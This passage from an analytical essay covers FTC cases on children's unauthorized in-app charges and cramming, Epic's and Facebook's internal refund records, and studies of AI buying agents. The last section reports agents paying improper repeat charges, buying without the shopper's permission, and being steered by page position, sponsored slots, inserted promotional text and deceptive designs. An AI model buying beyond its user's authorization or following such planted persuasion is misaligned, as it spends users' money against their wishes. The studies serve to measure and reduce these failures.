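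A user who gives an agent her card details and tells it to shop has authorized purchases more clearly than a parent who lends a child a tablet. If the agent then exceeds her price limit, a merchant could argue that it could not have known about the limit. That argument is weaker for a deployer, which normally has her instruction and can compare it with the order.

### The court's answer on unfairness

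The judge ruled on liability in April 2016 without a trial, after finding no real dispute about the important facts. He considered each of the three parts of the unfairness test.

On the first part, substantial injury, the judge held that billing people without permission is an injury in itself. Amazon argued that its customers had lost nothing because it had been generous with refunds. The judge replied that this argument "conflates complaints with the total universe of injury", according to the FTC. Given how the store worked, he thought it reasonable to conclude that many customers never knew they had made an in-app purchase.

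Customers who did notice the charges had to spend time getting their money back, and the judge counted this time as a further injury. Amazon's official policy said that in-app purchases were final. According to MediaPost, the judge thought many people would reasonably have taken this to mean that refunds weren't available. At least 1,573 customers asked for a refund and didn't get one.

Amazon gave the court five customer complaints along with its replies. In two replies, staff said purchases were not returnable, and in a third they called the refund a one-time courtesy. Five examples can't establish how Amazon usually behaved, but these show how a company can pay refunds while discouraging people from asking for them. In the model's terms, Amazon's practice kept the claim rate below what a clearly advertised refund policy would have produced.

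Under the second part of the test, the injury must be one that customers could not reasonably have avoided. Amazon said that customers could have turned on parental controls or asked for a refund. The judge answered that parents had no reason to guard against purchases inside an app labelled "FREE". Until June 2013, the only warning during the download appeared near the bottom of a long description, in the same type as the surrounding text. Amazon had also acknowledged in an internal marketing document that in-app purchasing wasn't "a concept widely known by customers".

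Under the third part, Amazon argued that customers preferred a quick and seamless purchase, and that this benefit outweighed the harm. The judge accepted that preference for the sake of argument, but found that Amazon could ask for consent and still keep purchases quick. He thought a clear request at the start might even be more seamless than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable password prompt formulas". A parent who answered one question on the first day would face fewer surprises than one who was prompted only at $20 or on a second purchase within five minutes.

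According to Kelley Drye, the court held Amazon liable even though the developers made the games and set the prices, because Amazon knew or should have known about the unauthorized charges, earned money from them and failed to act promptly. A deployer that takes a commission from independent merchants on its buying agent's purchases would be in much the same position.

### How many of the purchases were unauthorized?

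To calculate how much Amazon owed, the FTC had to estimate how many purchases parents had not approved. Amazon's sales records didn't show this, because an order looks the same whether a parent or a child placed it. Julie Miller, an FTC data analyst, found that users entered the wrong password 42.03% of the time at the prompts Amazon had introduced. She treated this as a reasonable estimate of how often children would have bought something without consent when there was no prompt.

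The reasoning is that a child who doesn't know the password will try to guess it, so a failed attempt marks a purchase that would have gone through under the old design. But adults mistype passwords too, and one person may fail several times before succeeding, which biases the estimate upward. Some children also know the password or give up when they see the prompt, which biases it downward. Nobody had measured either effect. The judge called the 42% rate "too inflated" to use, and later agreed with Amazon that it might include failed attempts unrelated to children's unauthorized purchases.

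Press reports differ on what Miller applied this rate to. Fortune (2017) wrote that parents were charged more than $86 million, and a Reuters report published by Fortune, *Judge Reaches Verdict on Amazon Purchases Made By Kids Without Parents’ Permission* (2016), called the $86 million "unauthorized charges". Digital Trends treated it as revenue from in-app purchases generally, 42% of which lacked consent. The Hill's *Judge rules $26 million in damages too high for Amazon’s unfair billing* (2016) gives the most precise account, describing $86.5 million in revenue from in-app purchases that required no password. The FTC considered these purchases "high-risk" for children, which is a much weaker claim than saying children made them all.

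The Hill's version also fits the arithmetic. Unauthorized purchases were 42.03% of $86.5 million, or $36.4 million. Amazon had already refunded about $10 million, which leaves $26.4 million, very close to the $26.5 million that the FTC requested. Part of the confusion arose because the court had meant to keep these figures secret. Reporters found they could read the blacked-out passages by copying them into a new document. Two outsiders then filed *Motion to Unseal and Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support Thereof*, written by the lawyers Levy, Michelman and Fitzpatrick (2016), asking the court to release the whole opinion.

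A rough estimate from these figures is that Amazon profited slightly from the errors. With a 30% commission, it would have earned $10.9 million on the $36.4 million in unauthorized purchases. It refunded $10 million, which is a claim rate of about 28% by value if all the refunds went to unauthorized purchases. A company that takes a 30% commission and pays the full refund itself breaks even at a claim rate of 30%.

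The result depends heavily on the estimate that the judge rejected. If only 20% of the high-risk purchases were unauthorized, the unauthorized ones would have totalled $17.3 million, the claim rate would have been 58%, and Amazon would have lost about $4.8 million on them. If the developers gave back their 70% share of each refund, however, Amazon would have profited in both cases, by $7.9 million under the rejected estimate and $2.2 million under the 20% figure. The court didn't need to resolve this, because unfairness depends on the injury to customers and not on the company's profit.

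### What Amazon had to do

The FTC wanted an injunction that would have banned Amazon from billing without consent and put it under 20 years of oversight. The judge refused because Amazon had fixed its prompts by June 2014, and he saw no real danger that it would go back to the old ones. Purchases of up to $1 on old Kindles still counted toward the money Amazon owed, but Amazon hadn't sold those devices since August 2012, and he didn't think they justified an injunction.

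A company in Amazon's position can therefore earn commissions for two and a half years, change its design before the FTC sues, and avoid long-term supervision. If it later weakened its prompts again, the FTC would have to start a new case instead of asking the court to punish it for disobeying an order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2016) thought the decision could also weaken the FTC's claim to injunctions in data-security cases. But refusing the injunction also gives companies more reason to fix problems early, since doing so can spare them 20 years of oversight.

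In November 2016, the judge also rejected the $26.5 million lump sum. He instead ordered Amazon to spend a year notifying customers and refunding those who made claims, which he preferred because it avoided estimating the total. He refused Amazon's request to pay in gift cards because customers would spend them at Amazon and the company would "undoubtedly recapture some of the profits that are at issue".

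The two remedies differ greatly in how they treat customers who don't file a claim. The lump sum would have made Amazon pay the estimated losses of every affected parent, including those who never noticed the charges. Under the claims process, Amazon kept its commission on every unauthorized purchase that nobody claimed. The judge ordered refunds on request despite having ruled that such refunds didn't cure the harm, because many customers were unaware of it. The new process improved on the earlier refunds because Amazon had to notify customers of the charges, and its website would list the purchases that might qualify. But the cost to Amazon still depended on the claim rate.

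Both sides appealed in January 2017, the FTC over the injunction and Amazon over liability. The judge postponed the refunds while the appeals were pending. The FTC warned that parents' memories of who had made which purchase would fade, and argued that nobody could know how many claims Amazon would receive, according to the court's 2017 order in *Federal Trade Commission v. Amazon.com, Inc*. The judge found the second argument "curious" because the FTC had insisted on its own figure for the total loss, and he again refused to order a lump sum.

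Amazon and the FTC dropped their appeals in April 2017, according to THE Journal's *Amazon to Refund $70 Million for In-App Purchases Made by Kids* (2017). The title overstates the outcome, because Amazon had to refund only customers who submitted claims. More than $70 million in charges, made between November 2011 and May 2016, were eligible. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington gave Amazon until June 1, 2017 to open the refund process. By then, a parent whose child had made a purchase in November 2011 could have waited more than five years.

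Amazon paid no civil penalty. Even the lump sum would only have compensated customers. Unless the developers contributed, however, it would have cost Amazon more than three times its $7.9 million commission on the charges in question.

### The case against intervention

Joshua Wright, then an FTC commissioner, voted against both the Apple settlement and the lawsuit against Amazon. In his Apple dissent, he objected that the company's billing practices had affected only a "miniscule percentage" of its customers (quoted in Ad Law Access, *Apple to Pay at Least $32.5 Million in Refunds*, 2014). He argued that everyone else benefited from buying several items without entering a password each time, and that the FTC should have studied these benefits far more carefully before demanding a change. In a reply to a member of the public who agreed with Wright, the FTC (2014) said he objected that the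 agency was substituting its judgment for Apple's on how to design Apple's products.

Whether a password prompt benefits customers depends on the share of purchases that are unwanted. Suppose that customers make 1,000 purchases at $5 each, and that a prompt takes five seconds and stops every unwanted purchase. If 1% are unwanted, the prompt saves customers $50. It adds about 83 minutes to the other 990 purchases, which is worth $27.50 if people value their time at $20 an hour, so the prompt is worthwhile. If only 0.1% are unwanted, the prompt saves $5 but costs nearly $28 in time, and customers would be better off without it.

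Wright's percentage doesn't measure this share, however, because it is based on complaints. Ramirez and Brill replied that many affected customers had never complained. Apple's stated policy was that all sales were final, and customers may not have thought a small charge was worth disputing. Few complaints could mean that children made few unauthorized purchases, or that parents noticed few of them. Ramirez and Brill also pointed out that a small harm to many people counts as substantial under the law.

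Apple's remedy was also much less of a burden than the one in the example. Apple could keep its 15-minute window and had to explain it only once on each device. Five seconds of reading adds almost no time per purchase when spread over everything a family buys on a tablet. Wright's argument is stronger against a rule requiring confirmation of every purchase, which the FTC didn't impose.

The legal scholar Geoffrey Manne made a similar criticism of the court in *FTC v Amazon* (2016). Amazon had built its business around one-click buying, which customers loved, and had spent heavily on designing its store. Manne thought its designers could judge a good checkout better than regulators or a judge. He also argued that parents could reasonably have avoided the harm by using Kindle FreeTime, a set of Amazon parental controls that could switch off in-app purchases completely. Amazon had told the FTC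 much the same in 2014, when it said that "constant iteration on behalf of customers" had produced these controls, eWeek reported.

Manne is right that a judge has no data on how many customers abandon a purchase when a prompt appears. But parental controls help only parents who know about the risk, and Amazon's marketing document suggests that many did not. Amazon's designers had better information than the court but worse incentives, because their employer earned 30% of every purchase that a prompt would have stopped. Competition for customers should have countered that incentive, and it partly did. Amazon required passwords for large purchases within four months, but it took more than two years longer to get clear consent for small ones.

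In his order postponing the refunds, the judge said he still disagreed with Amazon's legal arguments, including one based on Wright's dissent, but admitted "a small amount of room for debate". Both sides dropped their appeals, so no higher court decided who was right.

### Charges on phone bills

T-Mobile and AT&T let outside companies sell subscriptions by text message, typically for $9.99 a month, and collected the money through customers' phone bills. The subscriptions were for things like horoscopes, flirting tips and celebrity gossip. Some sellers signed people up without their agreement, a practice known as cramming. The phone companies kept part of the payment, though they played no part in choosing the victims.

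In its July 2014 complaint, the FTC alleged that T-Mobile kept 35% to 40% of each charge. For some subscriptions, T-Mobile had refunded as many as 40% of the customers billed in a single month. The agency argued that so many refunds were an obvious sign that people hadn't agreed to the charges, and that T-Mobile kept billing for some of these services for years after such warnings. The true share of unauthorized charges was probably higher, since some customers never noticed a $9.99 line on a long bill. The refund rate is better evidence than the failed passwords in the Amazon case because it counts people who asked for their money back, although a few of them may have subscribed willingly and changed their minds.

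T-Mobile called the complaint unfounded. It said that it had already stopped billing for these services and had started to offer refunds.

AT&T kept at least 35% of the third-party charges it put on customers' phone bills, according to the FTC's complaint of October 2014. In 2011, its customer service department received more than 1.3 million calls about these charges. In October 2011, AT&T told its staff to refund no more than two months of charges, however long the customer had been paying.

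A cap like this can make an error profitable even when the customer notices and complains. Suppose AT&T billed a customer for ten months before she called. She would have paid $99.90, of which AT&T would have kept about $35. A two-month refund would return $19.98 to her. Even if AT&T paid all of that itself, it would still be about $15 ahead, and she would have lost almost $80. The model's claim rate counts only whether a customer gets a refund, so this case would count as a success. The model's break-even point applies only if the refund duty covers the whole loss.

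Both companies settled before the end of 2014 and agreed to pay penalties as well as refunds. State governments and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, had joined the cases and could demand penalties under their own laws.

| Company | Share of each charge kept | Refunds | Penalties and other payments to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 30% | At least $32.5 million | None |
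| Google | 30% | At least $19 million | None |
| Amazon | 30% | Individual claims, with over $70 million eligible | None |
| AT&T | At least 35% | $80 million | $25 million |
| T-Mobile | 35% to 40% | At least $67.5 million | $22.5 million |

### How far the cases can be generalized

The FTC chooses which cases to bring, and complaints help it find them. Apple had received complaints from tens of thousands of customers before the agency acted, and AT&T had taken more than a million calls. The cases therefore overrepresent errors that people notice. A buying agent that regularly picked a $9.50 carton of eggs over an equally good $6 one would produce few complaints, so it might never attract an investigation, even if it cost users more in total than children's games did.

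Most companies that the FTC investigates settle, as Manne notes, so no court tests the evidence against them. The figures for Apple, Google, T-Mobile and AT&T come largely from the agency's allegations. Of the five companies, only Amazon had a court make findings against it, and even in that case the judge rejected the estimate of how many purchases were unauthorized.

The cases also offer no comparison with a company that had nothing to gain. All five companies kept roughly a third of each charge and continued to bill customers after many complaints. The model predicts this for a company that gains from each error, but a badly run company with no commission might have been just as slow to act. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need to know how much managers expected a fix to reduce sales. Amazon's emails show that managers knew about the problem, but not that they left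 it unfixed for the money. Documents from cases about Fortnite, a game made by Epic Games, and about games on Facebook provide more direct evidence of how companies weighed fixing the problem against losing sales.

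## What internal company records show: Fortnite and Facebook games

At both Epic Games and Facebook, employees proposed checks that would have prevented unwanted purchases, but colleagues worried that the checks would reduce sales.

### One-button purchases in Fortnite

Fortnite is free to play, and Epic makes money by selling virtual costumes, dance moves and other items. Players buy a game currency called V-Bucks with real money, then spend them on items. In December 2022, the FTC alleged that Epic had made it easy for players to make mistakes at both steps. Epic settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The public knows Epic's internal messages mainly from the passages the FTC chose to quote.

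Epic saved card details by default, which led to unauthorized purchases by children, according to the FTC's *Epic Games, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023). A child could buy V-Bucks without entering a password or the card's security code. One parent approved a single purchase for an 11-year-old son, who spent $140 over the next eight days. Epic's own fraud and risk consultant recommended asking for the security code, calling this "standard / best practice". Epic eventually did so, but the FTC alleged that Epic had already billed cardholders for millions of V-Bucks transactions, many of them unauthorized.

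The second step led to accidental purchases because a single button press could buy an item. On phones, the purchase button was right next to the preview button. On a PlayStation, the cross button previewed some items and the square button bought them, but for other items the buttons were reversed. Some players bought things while waking the game from sleep mode. Epic received more than a million complaints about unwanted charges.

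One employee described the lack of a confirmation screen as "a bit of a dark UX pattern", a user-experience design that tricks people into choices they didn't intend. Epic decided not to add the screen. GamesIndustry.biz's *New Year's Resolution 2023* (2023) quotes the FTC's allegation that Epic feared a confirmation button would add "friction" and "result in a decent number of people second guessing their purchase". Epic also expected to lose "impulse purchases".

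Read literally, Epic's worry about second-guessing was about losing deliberate sales rather than accidental ones, since someone who second-guesses a purchase meant to make it, at least for a moment. But a confirmation screen would have reduced both, and Epic knew from the complaints that accidental purchases were common.

### Making refunds harder to find

Epic refused refunds for some items, according to the FTC, and put the refund link for others under the game's settings. The employee who designed this process reported that he had chosen an obscure place in an "attempt to obfuscate the existence of the feature", and that no player had found it in the latest round of testing. When he asked whether to make it easier to find, a superior told him that "it is perfect where it is at". *Dark times for “Dark Patterns”* (Dial, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that Epic also limited each account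 to three refunds.

Epic added a prominent "Undo" button that players could press straight after a purchase. Later it renamed the button "Cancel Purchase", moved it to the small print at the bottom of the screen and made players hold it down instead of tapping it. Players then undid purchases 35% less often.

This change is stronger evidence against Epic than the missing confirmation screen, because an undo button doesn't stop anyone from buying something they want. The button worked only until the player left the shop screen, so nobody could wear a costume in a match and then return it. Accidental cancellations may account for some of the 35%, and Epic could argue that holding the button prevents them. But Epic didn't make players hold a button to buy, although an accidental purchase was worse for them than an accidental cancellation.

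Epic gained indirectly from these mistaken purchases. It had already received real money for the V-Bucks, and undoing a purchase only returned V-Bucks to the player's balance. A player who missed the undo button would run out of V-Bucks sooner and might buy more. Under the model's break-even rule for digital goods, Epic could have refunded nearly all of these purchases without losing money on them.

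Players could also ask their bank for a chargeback. According to the FTC, Epic locked the accounts of players who did, which cut them off from everything they had bought, sometimes worth thousands of dollars. A parent who disputed a $20 charge could lose access to $500 worth of a child's items. Even so, the FTC alleged, so many people disputed charges that Visa and Mastercard threatened Epic's ability to process payments. Desai and Riedl expect this sort of commercial pressure to discipline deployers, but Epic's lockouts weakened it by punishing customers who disputed charges.

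### What Epic conceded

In *Epic FTC Settlement and moving beyond long-standing industry practices*, Epic Games acknowledged that it had saved card details by default and disabled accounts after chargebacks. It said both practices were common in the industry, the first to speed up checkout and the second to prevent fraud, and that it had restored thousands of banned accounts. It didn't concede that it had hidden the refund link or knowingly profited from mistakes. One customer quoted by the FTC described the industry differently, writing that most other games companies had clear steps before a purchase.

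Epic said that Fortnite had offered refunds and an undo option since May 2018, but GamesIndustry.biz reported that, according to the FTC, in-app refunds began in June 2019. In September 2022, three months before the settlement, Epic began making players hold down a button to buy. Epic's statement doesn't include sales from before and after that change, which would show how much revenue had depended on the old design.

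The order the FTC finalized in March 2023 required Epic to pay $245 million for refunds, obtain express informed consent before charging anyone, and stop locking accounts over disputed charges. The FTC had put the unauthorized charges at "hundreds of millions of dollars". Epic also paid a $275 million penalty in a separate case about children's privacy. By June 2025, the FTC had sent players nearly $200 million in about 1.6 million payments, averaging roughly $124. As of March 2026, it was still reviewing later claims. Epic paid the whole refund sum to the agency, so unlike a company in Amazon's position, it could not save money by making claims difficult.

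### "Friendly fraud" in Facebook games

Facebook's records are older, but some of the original documents are public. Glynnis Bohannon sued the company in 2012 after her son spent $610.40 in the game Ninja Saga, and Facebook settled in 2016. In January 2019, the investigative news outlet Reveal got a court to release about 140 pages of internal documents and testimony from 2010 to 2014, with some redactions. A month later, the Consumer Federation of America (2019) and 16 other groups attached several of the documents to a letter asking the FTC to investigate.

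Outside developers made the games, and Facebook collected the payments and often kept 30%, according to Truthdig's *Facebook Is Still Letting Kids Get Duped*. Facebook stored a customer's card details after any purchase, so a parent who had once bought an ad could end up paying for a child's game.

Like Google employees, Facebook employees used the term "friendly fraud" for unauthorized charges made by a child or adult the cardholder knew. As at Amazon, these purchases looked like normal sales in the company's records.

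In February 2012, the game developer Rovio launched Angry Birds on Facebook. Rovio soon asked why customers were getting back 5–10% of what they spent. A Facebook employee looked into the refunds and attributed about 93% of them to friendly fraud, in the category "minor using app on parent's/grandparent's account", according to The Next Web's *Facebook memos show reluctance to prevent 5-year-olds from making accidental purchases* (2019). Just over half of the adults gave the child's age, which averaged about five. Most had known the child was playing but had expected Facebook to ask for a password before charging them.

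The 93% is a share of refunds, not of all purchases. According to another email in the exchange, refunds were few by number of orders but higher by value because a few orders were large. Parents may have missed the small orders. One employee pointed out that only about half of Facebook's customers seemed to be receiving emailed receipts.

A year earlier, Facebook had studied purchases made from minors' accounts between October 2010 and January 2011. The table shows what happened to those purchases.

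| Accounts | Spending | Refunds | Chargebacks | Share returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,447 that reviewers had flagged as possibly underage | $755,000 | $40,000 | $255,000 | 39% |
| 84,030 others, with stated ages of 13 to 17 | $3.6 million | $88,000 | $335,000 | 12% |

In the larger group, banks reversed about 9% of the spending. A typical business has a chargeback rate of 0.5%, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Facebook ignored solution to children overspending in games*. But the Facebook analyst who wrote the study stressed the 88% of spending that customers hadn't recovered, called it "good" revenue, and seems to have taken it as support for the company's policy of refusing certain refunds.

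This definition of "good" includes every unnoticed error, as well as purchases that parents disputed unsuccessfully. The study left out children who used an adult's account, as the five-year-olds playing Angry Birds did, so it missed many of the purchases most likely to be unauthorized.

The figures suggest why Facebook might have tolerated so many disputes. If it kept 30% of each purchase and bore the full cost of refunds and chargebacks, it would have earned about $657,000 from the larger group, before bank fees, and lost about $69,000 on the flagged accounts. If developers returned their share of disputed payments, Facebook would have made money on both.

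### Advice to developers

In November 2011, a Facebook employee circulated a list of topics for educating developers about refunds and fraud. The topics included friendly fraud and "why you shouldn't try to block it", and why developers shouldn't focus on losses ("virtual goods bear no cost"). A later item recommended giving unhappy customers virtual items instead of money.

Press reports combined the last two points, making the employee appear to recommend virtual items because they cost nothing. The original lists the points in separate places. It was also a draft on which the employee wanted comments, and it doesn't show what developers eventually heard. Either way, a parent who accepts a free virtual sword instead of a $50 refund costs the developer nothing, and the developer and Facebook keep the $50.

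Facebook also refused many refunds outright. In one case, a 15-year-old girl spent $6,545 in 17 days. Employees discussing her case called her a "whale", a casino term for a big gambler, and decided not to refund the money.

### The six-digit test

The best evidence on a possible fix comes from a test Facebook ran in fall 2011. According to The Daily Beast's *Facebook Could Have Stopped Young Kids From Spending Millions on Games*, one group of minors had to enter the first six digits of the stored card number before spending more than $75 in one transaction, which a child without the card probably couldn't do. Chargebacks and refund requests were 27.8% in this group, compared with 39.9% in a control group that could still buy with a single click.

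The check therefore reduced the rate by about 30%, but it covered few purchases. Facebook processed an estimated 14 million purchases by minors between February 2008 and June 2014, worth $35 million. They averaged $2.50, so at most about 3% of them could have exceeded $75. Like Amazon's $20 password threshold, the check applied to the errors that customers were most likely to dispute. When a customer won a dispute, Facebook had to pay processing fees and penalties.

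The analyst who ran the test also reported, as a drawback, that the check had "blocked a fair amount of users from purchasing in the test apps". In a 2014 deposition, Facebook's director of risk and payment operations testified that the company never rolled out the check.

Accounts differ on why Facebook dropped the six-digit check. The Associated Press' *Memos* (2019) reported that Facebook didn't adopt protective measures for fear of losing revenue. The Daily Beast found no explanation for this particular decision in the released documents. The closest thing to one is a February 2012 email from the Angry Birds discussion, in which an employee warned that models to reduce friendly fraud "would most likely block good TPV", or total payment volume. He was writing about software that would guess which purchases to stop, not about asking for card digits, so the email shows how one employee weighed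 fraud prevention against sales but isn't direct evidence of why Facebook dropped the check.

### Did the check block purchases that people wanted?

Facebook may have had an innocent reason to drop the check. An adult might have approved a purchase but not been there to read out the card number, or a teenager with permission might have given up. If such cases were common, the check would have harmed willing customers as well as the company.

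The reported results can't settle the matter, because even a perfect check would have blocked many users. Suppose that customers make 1,000 purchases without the check and dispute 399 of them. A check that stopped only purchases customers would have disputed would need to stop 168 of them to lower the dispute rate to 27.8%. Sales would fall by nearly 17%, even though every customer who wanted to buy something still could.

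If the check also stopped 120 of the 601 undisputed purchases, it would have to stop 214 disputed ones to produce the same 27.8%. If each purchase cost $100 and Facebook's share was 30%, Facebook would lose $3,600 in commission on the undisputed purchases. Assuming it would have had to give back its commission on the disputed ones anyway, the check would make up for that loss only if each dispute cost at least $17 to handle. If disputes cost less than that, Facebook would lose money even though the check stopped more disputed purchases than undisputed ones.

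Some of those 120 purchases may have been unwanted, since some parents never notice a charge. Facebook could have checked by counting how many blocked users came back with the card, or by asking the cardholders. It did survey parents at about this time, and many didn't know it had stored their cards, which makes it harder to assume that parents had approved the undisputed purchases.

The innocent explanation is also weaker for Facebook's other choices. Facebook could have sent every customer a receipt and refunded the clearest cases without blocking any purchases. Gizmodo reported that the analyst who ran the test suggested such refunds for "blatant" purchases by minors. But both measures would have raised the claim rate and so reduced what Facebook earned from errors.

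### Facebook's response

When the documents came out, Facebook said that it routinely examined its practices and that in 2016 it had updated its terms and provided dedicated resources for refund requests involving minors. Facebook didn't explain in its statement why it had rejected its employees' proposals, according to the Associated Press.

Facebook admitted no wrongdoing in the 2016 settlement. It agreed that, for three years, its refund form would include a checkbox for purchases made by minors and trained staff would handle those requests. The two children named in the lawsuit received $5,000 each, but Facebook didn't have to refund everyone else or ask for authorization before a child's purchase.

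Later in 2019, Truthdig reported that Facebook still let a developer's chargeback rate reach 5% before considering a penalty. Facebook replied that its overall rate was well below 1%. Both can be true, because a few games with high chargeback rates have little effect on the average across a large platform.

### What the records leave out

Companies seldom publish emails about fixes they rejected. The Epic and Facebook records became public through an investigation and a lawsuit, and records on scam advertising at Facebook's parent company, Meta, were leaked. A company that added a confirmation screen when its staff first asked for one would have given nobody a reason to sue, and its emails would have stayed private. These two cases therefore can't show how often companies keep a profitable error. Epic said it followed industry practice, which would suggest that the conduct was common, but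 it had an obvious reason to say so.

The FTC, the plaintiffs' lawyers and journalists also selected the most damaging passages. The FTC described the concern about impulse purchases as "among" Epic's reasons for rejecting a confirmation screen, but did not list the others in its public summary. One employee's message also may not reflect what the decision-maker thought.

The order against Epic could make future evidence more complete. For ten years, Epic must create records that include any market, behavioral or psychological research it carries out, and it must keep each record for five years. Dial and colleagues point out that this covers eye-tracking studies and recordings of players' sessions. If Epic tests another purchase screen, the FTC can ask for the research without first bringing a new case.

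## Experiments on the errors of AI buying agents

Epic and Facebook could have prevented many unwanted purchases by adding one screen. A buying agent can also make its own mistakes after the user has told it to shop, and preventing those takes a more accurate agent. If deployers could not build one, refund duties and penalties would only change who pays for the errors. Researchers have tested agents in simulated shops, where they can compare the order with what the user asked for.

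### Wrong items, repeat payments and broken budgets

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 current models on 80 payment tasks each. The agents had to buy data from simulated sellers within a budget, use it to answer a question and report what they had spent. They paid real money in a digital currency tied to the dollar, though many items cost only a tenth of a cent. Some sellers cheated, for example by quoting more than the listed price or demanding a second payment for data the agent had already bought.

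Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of those failures (about 12% of all runs) included a payment or budget error. The models differed greatly. The table shows the share of tasks that each of seven models completed correctly.

| Model | Calculation tasks | Budget tasks | Tasks with dishonest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
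| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 100% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 89% | 100% | 27% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 70% | 93% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 74% | 8% |

The first three models each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no payment or budget errors. Each model tried each task only once, so a model with a true rate of 3% or 4% for such errors could still have made none. BlockRun, the company that developed the benchmark, also runs the service the agents used to reach the models.

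Sellers demanded a repeat payment 108 times, and the agents paid 52 times. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine demands it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, paid all nine. A deployer can therefore avoid this error today by choosing a different model.

Agents that fail a task don't always spend more than agents that pass it. In one example, Sonnet paid a seller another tenth of a cent for a document it already had. Opus refused, then bought the same document from a different seller for one cent. Opus passed and Sonnet failed, even though Opus spent more in total (2.2 cents versus 1.3 cents). The benchmark measures whether agents accept improper charges, which is only loosely related to how much users lose.

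Agents have followed simple shopping instructions well for some time. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that showed eight products on a page. They asked agents to buy within a price limit, or to find a certain color or brand, and ran 50 trials for each task and product category. The newest models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, made almost no mistakes.

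The same models did worse when they had to notice a good deal without instructions. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 missed it about 9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed a 1% discount in more than 63% of trials. Error rates were lower for newer models and larger discounts, so these figures probably overstate how often a late-2026 agent would overpay in the same shop.

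Better models can't fix every budget error, because some begin on the merchant's website. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) describes an agent with a fixed budget for three nights at a resort. The agent read everything on the rate page and still couldn't tell whether the stay would fit the budget. In such cases, the deployer can make the agent stop and ask when the total is unclear.

### Buying without permission

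An agent can find a suitable item and still lack permission to buy it, as Operator did with the eggs. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested 16 models on clothing purchases and hotel bookings, varying one detail at a time, such as whether the reviews answered the shopper's main concern or whether the item was returnable. Fifteen people played the shopper and decided whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy.

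The models often bought without asking in cases where a person would not have allowed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 39% of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 51%, and the two worst models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-Next-80B, in 87%.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. The researchers told the agents that the shopper didn't want to hear from them unless truly necessary, and that stopping at a recommendation would leave the task unfinished. A deployer that earns a commission might well write similar instructions. With the most cautious wording, the agents almost never bought on weak evidence, but they also held back from many purchases that people would have allowed.

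People also disagree about when an agent should ask before buying. Even when the item suited the shopper, was returnable and had a normal price, 37 of 63 judgments were against buying it without asking. A deployer that picks one setting for all its users will therefore ask some of them to approve too many purchases and buy things that others didn't want. However, the participants were judging invented cases and weren't spending their own money.

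Still, many of the unwanted purchases look preventable, because in 60% of the cases where the models bought despite weak evidence, they had themselves marked the evidence as missing or conflicting.

### How pages and sellers sway agents

In another experiment, Allouah and colleagues shuffled the eight products at random, so that a product's place on the page was unrelated to its quality. They created 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

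Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain list of data instead of a web page. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A deployer would therefore have to repeat its tests after each update.

More computing may make agents less biased by a product's position. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering). Position affected the agents' choices mainly at low effort. Higher effort uses more computing, so a deployer that wants to save money has a reason to choose the setting with more bias.

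The evidence on sponsored products seems contradictory at first. Allouah and colleagues found that a "Sponsored" label made agents less likely to choose a product, while an "Overall Pick" label made them more likely to. But in *CAVEAT* (2026), which tested agents in shops designed to serve the platform's interests, sponsored placement reduced how often GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product, from 100% of trials to 63.3%. When the researchers moved a worse product into a sponsored slot, the agent's purchases of it rose from 0 out of 60 to 48 out of 60.

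The two studies' results probably differ because of product position. Allouah and colleagues assigned labels and positions separately, whereas the sponsored slots in *CAVEAT* were near the top of the search results. An agent may distrust the label and still favor the product because of where it appears. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies also used different models and shops.

Outside the laboratory, ads shown to agents often lack a label that could make the agents distrust them. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 public servers that offer agents tools such as product search. Only 226 returned ads in the tests, but just 9.3% of the 6,499 ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored. Experiments with clearly labelled ads may therefore overstate how well agents resist ads in practice.

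Sellers can also influence agents by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite descriptions using competitors' sales data. A single rewrite significantly increased the product's sales in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain in market share was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. With eight products on the page, the average share is 12.5%, so a product with that share would sell 20% to 48% more without any change in quality or price.

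Extra reasoning may not protect agents from the influence of promotional text. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), researchers inserted such text into the material agents read before ranking products. The models it swayed at low reasoning effort, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also swayed at high effort.

Agents can also choose badly when they deal with other agents. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated a market in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Every model showed a severe bias toward the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. The customers and businesses were fictional, but a real marketplace that controls how quickly offers arrive could exploit the same bias.

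Manipulative page design, which an Epic employee recognized in Fortnite, also works on AI agents. *Don't Click That* (2026) cites one study in which deceptive pages misled agents 70% of the time and humans 31% of the time, and another in which a single manipulative feature led agents away from their task 41% of the time. In the second study, more capable agents were more susceptible. Better models may therefore make fewer arithmetic and budget errors without becoming harder to manipulate.

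### Does the agent serve the deployer or the user?

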